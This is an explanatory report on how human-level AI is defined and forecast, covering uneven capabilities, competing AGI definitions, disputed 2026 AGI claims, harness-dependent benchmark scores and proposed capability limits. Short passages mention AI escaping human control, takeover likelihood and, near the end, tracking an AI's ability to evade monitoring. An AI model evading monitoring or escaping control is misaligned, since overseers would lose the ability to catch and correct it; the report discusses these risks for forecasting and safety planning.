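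### Why the gaps may last

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner gives several reasons to expect AI to stay uneven. Developers can train an AI intensively on mathematics and code because the answers are easy to check, but nobody can quickly check a business strategy. An AI can read a whole codebase as text, but it would have more trouble replacing Toner's colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University, because that job depends on knowing which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. AI is also easier to use where nobody is trying to trick it, as in a scientist's own research, than on the open web or in a war.

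Her last reason concerns the boundary between cognitive and physical work. This boundary matters for TED-AI because Greenblatt defines cognitive tasks as those that people can do remotely. Toner's husband, a chemist, once had an adviser with 40 or 50 years of laboratory experience. The adviser could have done his job by video call, so the job is cognitive by Greenblatt's definition. But Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI doing it well without having spent years tinkering with equipment.

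Toner accepts that AI may eventually beat people at everything and may soon be very disruptive. She is mainly interested in the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. The main counterargument is that automated AI researchers could quickly fix AI's remaining weaknesses. Greenblatt expects them to do so within about a year.

Individual gaps have often closed quickly. Toner's own example was models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to count how many times two lines crossed, and Gemini's visual reasoning went from below to above the human average in one generation. But closing one gap quickly doesn't mean the rest will close at the same time.

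### How far the weakest abilities delay the milestone

Suppose that remote work consists of 20 equally important skills, and that AI reaches expert level at each on an independent date drawn from a bell curve centred on the start of 2028, with a standard deviation of two years. On average, AI would reach expert level at the last skill in late 2031 and at the second-last in late 2030. A definition that requires 95% of the skills allows one exception, so AI would on average meet it in late 2030.

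By then, AI would have been at expert level in a typical skill for almost three years. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, AI would have roughly 600 times as much effective compute as when it matched experts at that skill, and it would probably be far better at it than they are. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

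A forecaster can always push back the date for "all tasks" by dividing work more finely, but the date stabilizes if the definition allows exceptions, for example by requiring only 95% of tasks. If there were 100 skills, the expected date for the last would move from late 2031 to the start of 2033, but the date for 95% of them only from late 2030 to early 2031. LEAP's definition has to hold in every non-physical occupation, so one occupation where AI progress is slow could delay it for years.

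The illustration also assumes that the dates are independent. In reality, more computing power or automated AI research would bring many skills forward together. The table shows what happens with 20 skills if part of the variation in their dates comes from causes that affect all of them equally:

| Variation from shared causes | 95% of skills | All skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 | Late 2031 |
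| Half | Start of 2030 | Summer 2030 |
| 90% | Late 2028 | Early 2029 |

If shared causes account for 90% of the variation, AI meets the 95% standard less than a year after it masters the typical skill. The objection is then much weaker, because the first AI to qualify has had little time to improve beyond human level at the skills it mastered earlier. Nobody has measured this share for real skills.

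### Two attempts to keep a human scale

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with one well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence based on a century of test results, to divide thinking into ten broad abilities. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and an AI that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
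|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the project's page still listed only these two models, so the systems that did that year's mathematics and physics had no official score.

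GPT-5 scored zero on lasting memory of recent experience. A person can describe the main conflict in a film they watched last weekend, but GPT-5 couldn't unless someone gave it the information again. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers hide this weakness by letting models read enormous amounts of text at once, which works poorly for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

The ten-point limit prevents superhuman strengths from making up for weaknesses elsewhere. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proves famous conjectures can't score higher there. But ordinary strengths can still add up to a high total that hides a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

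*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) instead penalises uneven scores. Its measure averages the results of a range of formulas, from the ordinary mean to stricter ones that give more weight to the weakest abilities. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point above the earlier figure) to 24%. The geometric mean, one of the stricter formulas, gives 16%.

That 16% is mostly an artefact of how Fourati handles a score of zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so he replaces the zero with a tiny number. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. The formula is also very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. Raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 3 points out of 10 would lift its geometric mean from 16% to 55%, but its ordinary mean only from 58% to 61%. Which formula is more suitable depends on how far one ability can substitute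 for another, and that varies with the work. An AI that runs a laboratory needs long-term memory, for example, while answering single questions hardly requires it.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI use several human standards instead of one. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades performance separately from generality, so an AI can be superhuman in one narrow field without being general. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists the grades above "No AI" as Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. Competent means matching the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert the 90th, and Superhuman means outperforming everyone. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update rated current AI as Emerging but not yet Competent.

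It isn't clear how these levels apply to a very uneven AI. Genewein and colleagues take Competent to mean reaching the median human level on "most" cognitive tasks, which allows for many weaknesses. But the 2026 paper on jaggedness, which has the same lead author as Levels of AGI, treats an AI's level as its floor, the general level of ability that its peaks rise above. An AI with a few severe weaknesses could therefore rank very high on the first reading and very low on the second.

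### One uneven system under six definitions

A hypothetical AI costs less than human workers and beats top experts at almost all cognitive work. But it misreads complicated images that an ordinary adult would understand, and it learns nothing lasting from experience, so it must rely on notes. It is on sale and can fully do 70% of American remote jobs. At an AI company, it can do all the coding and has the research taste of a staff of top researchers, within the computing limits for SAR.

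| Definition | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | It does most cognitive work, but physical work may count too |
| LEAP's AGI | No | It fails in occupations such as mechanical design, where many tasks involve images |
| TED-AI | No | It can do 70% of remote jobs, and the test requires 95% |
| SAR | Yes | Neither weakness stops it from automating AI research |
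| Ten-ability score | No | It scores about 85: full marks for eight abilities, half for vision and none for storing memories |
| Levels of AGI | Unclear | It is Superhuman at most tasks, but its floor may only be Emerging |

A forecaster who tracked only TED-AI would conclude that human-level AI hadn't arrived, even though AI had already begun improving itself without human researchers. In this case the objection's fourth claim is correct, and a date for SAR would be more useful than one for TED-AI.

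Some AI achievements have already come before TED-AI. Genewein and colleagues list several, including a solution to a form of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, faster methods for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. Morris and colleagues expect that AI with strengths in the right areas could transform society long before its general level is high enough to count as AGI. Toner similarly asks whether the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can simply take a remote employee's place, will arrive before everything else has changed.

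Morris and colleagues suggest that whether AI replaces workers depends on how uneven its abilities are. Very uneven AI would tend to complement people, who can earn a living from the tasks it does badly. More even AI might have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than people, and then replace them rapidly. If this is right, wholesale replacement is most likely when AI no longer has major weaknesses, which is roughly what TED-AI describes.

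### Dangerous abilities that come first

An AI can be dangerous without being good at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that could engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, one that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and one that could do all of AI research without people. Astra's perfect score on the test of exploiting software flaws suggests cyber abilities are well ahead of others. In another case that Genewein and colleagues cite, AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The AI also drafted patches, but an attacker could use the same ability to find flaws in order to break in.

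Anyone who waits for human-level AI before preparing for such attacks will therefore be too late. The sensible response is to set a separate trigger for each ability, which doesn't require deciding whether AGI has arrived. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on whether a new capability changes a specific risk, such as the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They also propose reconsidering plans that assume long timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

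General ability still matters for some dangers. Morris and colleagues argue that planning a biological attack requires reasoning and specialist knowledge as well as technical skill, so a rise in AI's overall level may be an early warning of this danger. They also think a very uneven AI may be less likely to escape human control, because it needs people to make up for its weaknesses. Unevenness offers little protection against deliberate misuse, since the person misusing the AI can supply what it lacks.

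### How fast AI passes through the human range

Another objection is that AI will pass through the human range too quickly for the human level to matter. Some AI safety researchers have claimed that once AI can do a task at all, it vastly exceeds every human at it immediately or very soon afterwards.

Go is the usual example. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Computers went from beating a professional to beating the best human in 19 months. In chess, the equivalent step took nine years, from Deep Thought's win against the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988 to Deep Blue's victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

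Even in Go, progress through the human range looks slow if that range starts with complete novices. Programs could beat novices around 1970 but took almost another half century to beat champions. In chess, a program was competing in human tournaments in 1967, 30 years before Deep Blue's victory.

AI has also progressed more slowly in coding than the claim implies. In early 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median entrant in programming contests. Almost five years later, AI writes most of the code at leading companies, but at Google DeepMind people still had to steer or contribute to most changes. When critics raised examples like these, one defender of the original claim conceded that it was exaggerated and suggested saying instead that AI usually outcompetes people within a handful of years of becoming competitive with professionals.

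One AI safety researcher thinks an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if there were three years with AIs roughly as good as people at broad skills before much more capable ones arrived. Others reply that nobody can predict such a period well enough to rely on it.

If AI passes through the human range quickly at each task, but at very different times for different tasks, then at any given moment it will be far ahead of people at some tasks, far behind at others, and level with them at few, if any. "Human level" then describes the AI poorly, but a forecaster can still predict when it will have overtaken people at 95% of tasks. The date for each task would also depend less on whether the AI is compared with a median professional or a top expert.

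### When people stop being the bottleneck

The best reason to keep a demanding threshold is that the work still left to people can limit overall speed. Suppose people do 5% of the work on a project and AI does the rest instantly. If the human work takes as long as before, the project can go at most 20 times as fast. If people do 1%, the limit is 100 times. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still require people to become economic bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them too.

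AI's weakest essential abilities determine when this limit disappears, so a definition based on those abilities suits forecasts of that date. The date can still be right even if AI is far above the human level at most other things by then. Toner expects "centaurs", people and AI working together, to remain important for quite a long time because people can compensate for AI's weaknesses. A threshold based on AI's weakest essential abilities roughly marks the end of that period for cognitive work.

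TED-AI marks this point only if nothing important depends on the 5% of jobs it can leave out, which might include chip design. The limit on cognitive work could also disappear while laboratories and factories still needed people for physical work.

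## Whether forecasts of human-level AI can be checked

Forecasters can learn from a prediction of human-level AI only if someone can tell when AI has reached that level. In September 2026, senior figures at two leading AI companies said that AI had reached it or very nearly had, but there was no agreed way to check whether they were right.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. In an interview from just before the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to this period, perhaps to Astra itself (Thompson, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, 2026). The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was less sure which model had achieved it. According to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*,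 he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared more bluntly on September 8 that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). He had already declared this once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, so Huang was also advertising his company's product.

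### Astra and the published tests

Neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. There are many because the field has never accepted one. Turing's imitation game tests conversation, Nils Nilsson's employment test covers ordinary jobs, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

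Nobody had tried several of these tests on Astra, and the only evidence on the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. Astra's available scores ranged from 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified.

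Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that even an exact result can be hard to interpret. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that controls a model's tools and memory, and 99.9% with an adapter from OpenAI that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. The higher score cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that with the adapter Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than at the highest setting with the standard harness.

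OpenAI gave only the 99.9% score in the opening of its launch announcement. Many press reports then compared it with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the standard harness. But OpenAI had already shown, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the same two changes to the harness tripled Sol's scores. Some of the apparent improvement between the models therefore came from the change of harness.

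Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness is the same for every model, so it is better for comparing models. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing AI with people. But a forecast that AI would score 90% by September 2026 would have come true with the adapter and failed with the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December, again only with the adapter.

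Even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether AGI had arrived. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. This is impressive evidence of efficiency, but only on one kind of puzzle. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected it to have more trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that enthusiasts could try the model before its release but sceptics could not.

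In October, the investor Nathan Benaich made a prediction that will be even harder to judge. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) ended with nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which was simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, which few forecasters do. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. That rule doesn't help with "AGI 2027", which states no conditions, whereas anyone could look up the result of his earlier prediction that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm. In late 2027, he could cite Huang to argue that he was right about AGI, and a critic could cite LEAP's definition to argue that he was wrong.

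### Whether the word refers to anything

Hanna and Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the term "AGI" is too vague to refer to any particular technology, and that people define it to suit their own interests. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was trying to build AGI, said he had no short definition of it. In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender also think the promise of AGI has helped justify enormous spending on data centres and a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. They advise asking people who invoke AGI which social or political problems they want to cover up.

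The September statements fit this argument well, since Brockman was promoting the model and Huang sells the chips. But a speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim, not evidence that it is false. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs that are good only at predicting words, which badly understates the abilities of systems that now solve famous mathematical problems. Their objection about vagueness is strong against "AGI" used without a definition, but much weaker against LEAP's definition or TED-AI. The profit target is the easiest definition to check, since accountants could do it, but it has the least to do with intelligence.

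Because of the same vagueness, *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recommends that researchers replace AGI as their overall goal with several more specific ones and give more people a say in choosing them.

One reply to the charge of vagueness is that a loose term causes trouble only when its target is close, as in Ord's comparison to a cloud around a mountain. A LessWrong post, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, uses the example of a holiday in New York to make this argument. Travellers who are far away all know which direction to go. As they get closer, they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, then which theatre and which seats, and once they are in Times Square the original plan no longer helps them.

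A loose term can be good enough for a long-range forecast. Legg's dates for minimal and full AGI are three to six years apart. That gap hardly matters for a prediction made in 2001 about 2028, but it is several times longer than the period "AGI 2027" covers.

The LessWrong post goes further and treats the disagreement as a sign that AGI is close, but this is less convincing because people already disagreed about what "human-level" meant when it was a long way off. More than a decade ago, one expert surveyed by Müller and Bostrom objected that they couldn't say what a typical human is. The newer disagreement is about whether an existing system qualifies, which does suggest that AI has come closer to human level. But some of the confusion comes from changes in what people mean by "AGI". Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use the term when they mean superintelligence, or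 when they are wondering whether a machine is conscious.

### Why precise definitions are hard to check

A precise definition can still describe an experiment that nobody will ever run. The AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI depends on what would happen if the AI arrived in the present day and had three months to prepare. But employers adopt each new model as it comes out and redesign jobs around it, so every new AI will arrive in an economy that has already adjusted to its predecessors. The tests for the automated coder and SAR compare AI working alone with people working without AI, and no leading company is likely to try either arrangement.

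Researchers could approximate the TED-AI test by sampling. Suppose they picked 100 remote jobs at random from a list made in December 2025, and after three months' preparation an AI could fully do 95 of them. Because the sample is small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If AI had taken two years to go from 50% of jobs to 90%, going from 89% to 98% might take 12 to 20 months, depending on how much progress slows near the top. The trial would therefore leave the milestone's date uncertain by a year or more. A sample of 1,000 jobs would narrow the range to about 93–96%, but they would need 1,000 employers willing to hand a job over to AI.

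The human side of the comparison changes too. Greenblatt's experts can use only the AI of January 2023, and LEAP compares AI with professionals by 2025 standards. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. He can judge this because he learned to do research before such tools existed. Someone who starts a career in 2027 may never learn what they could have done without AI, and experienced people may lose skills they stop using. A comparison made years later could then favour the AI even if the AI hadn't improved.

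One way to check these forecasts is to record human performance in advance. ARC Prize had people play its games and counted their actions, so it can compare any future AI with those results. This works well for short puzzles. Doing the same for a top patent lawyer or drug developer would mean recording months of confidential work before AI changed the job.

Outsiders also can't see the most capable systems. In December, Anthropic published results for three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A milestone such as SAR could therefore be reached months before the public had any direct evidence of it.

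Access to a company doesn't remove all doubt. METR had extensive access to Anthropic when it estimated how much AI was speeding up research, but both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were still very uncertain how to combine the evidence. Anthropic also redacted some information so sensitive that METR found it hard to describe what was missing.

Sarma and colleagues think that AI companies are best placed to monitor how much of their research AI does, but that they may be reluctant to publish the results unless others do too, because competitors and regulators would see them. Anthropic has started publishing such results in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to give evaluators from several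 outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. If other companies did the same, outsiders would have a much better chance of noticing SAR. They would learn little about TED-AI, because none of these figures measure how well AI can do the work of lawyers or engineers.

### What past forecasts show

In October 2026, Todd compared earlier forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Most had been too slow:

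| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
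| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd found that what these leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

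He also rates *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts, although events moved more slowly than in its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised this to about 75%. Even this result depended on the method. Grouping the predictions into categories gave the original figure, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

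These results are good evidence about who understood the recent trend, but weaker evidence about who will be right about TED-AI. The questions were about test scores, revenue and other near-term outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against. The errors also share a cause. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The faster progress did last, so many forecasts were too low at once. A forecaster who assumed it would continue may have done well on every question because of that one correct assumption.

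Predicting test scores also differs from predicting what AI with those scores will be able to do. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more than three years too slow, but he and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment yet. Someone who had known the FrontierMath score in advance might easily have mispredicted those effects.

The last row of the table is the closest thing to a test of long-range forecasting. The researchers' median date, from a later survey in the same series as the one by Grace and colleagues, was 28 years too late. This is a good reason to distrust that series' date of 2047 for HLMI, but it doesn't provide a better date. Respondents may have assumed that an AI would need broad human-level ability to solve such a problem, and it turned out not to. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of an AI solving one by the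 end of 2027.

Even when a milestone clearly arrives, it may not show which forecaster was right. If the automated coder arrived in mid-2028, the date would fall inside the 80% ranges that Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland all gave in August. Kokotajlo would deserve more credit because he had put more probability near that date, but one event can't show whether any of them is well calibrated.

### Measures that don't mention people

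Forecasts of coding uplift don't require a definition of human level. A company could run a randomised trial on its own engineers to check a forecast that uplift will reach 5 by a certain date. The trial would still need a human baseline of engineers working without AI, and they will become harder to find as fewer people remember how to work that way. It would also measure only coding. An uplift of 5 would matter a great deal for the pace of AI research, but it wouldn't show whether AI could replace a lawyer or help someone make a pathogen.

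OpenAI has proposed a measure with no human baseline. Companies pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text before they train it to be useful. The model's pretraining loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. If *p* were always 50%, the loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so here it would be 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

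In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses since GPT-3.5, accepting that this would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) gives the figures as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. It calls them perplexities, but perplexity can't be less than 1, so they must be losses.

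Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Sam Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up.

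Loss has an advantage over test scores because it doesn't depend on the harness. But it also misses capability gained from better software, which raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9% without changing its pretraining loss. A loss of 0.73 also doesn't show how an AI compares with people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. On OpenAI's chart, the range from 0.68 to 0.70 has only a question mark. Pachocki said he didn't know what abilities a model in that range would have, and that today's tests might not cover them.

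Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them:

- Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code.
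- Companies can change the figure by altering how they organise training or format the evaluation.
- A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

His figures strongly support the first objection. They compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
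| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model in the table.

The companies' losses also aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. Outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' losses are falling, but a limit of 0.70 would mean something different at each company. Measuring loss on a shared set of text would solve this if every company kept that text out of its training data. The third objection is a prediction about how companies would behave, so the published figures can't confirm it. The index Kaplan uses to show what loss doesn't measure combines ordinary tests, so it can saturate, and its scores depend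 on the harness.

Training compute is another measure that doesn't compare AI with people, and it too can miss important progress. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 calculations each to train. A limit set at that level would not have applied to those models.

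| Target | How someone could check it | What its date would show |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI", undefined | No agreed way | Depends on the reader |
| TED-AI | Trials on a large sample of remote jobs | When AI can replace almost all remote workers |
| SAR | Access to a company's internal evidence | When AI research no longer needs people |
| Coding uplift of 5 | A randomised trial | When AI makes engineers five times as fast |
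| Pretraining loss of 0.70 | Measurement on an agreed text | When models predict that text this well |

According to oaoage, Kaplan prefers to track a model's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies can start measuring all of these now, but to set limits they would still have to decide how much is too much. At least one of those limits would still be defined relative to people, because an AI is too good at evading monitoring when the people responsible for it can no longer catch it with the tools they have.
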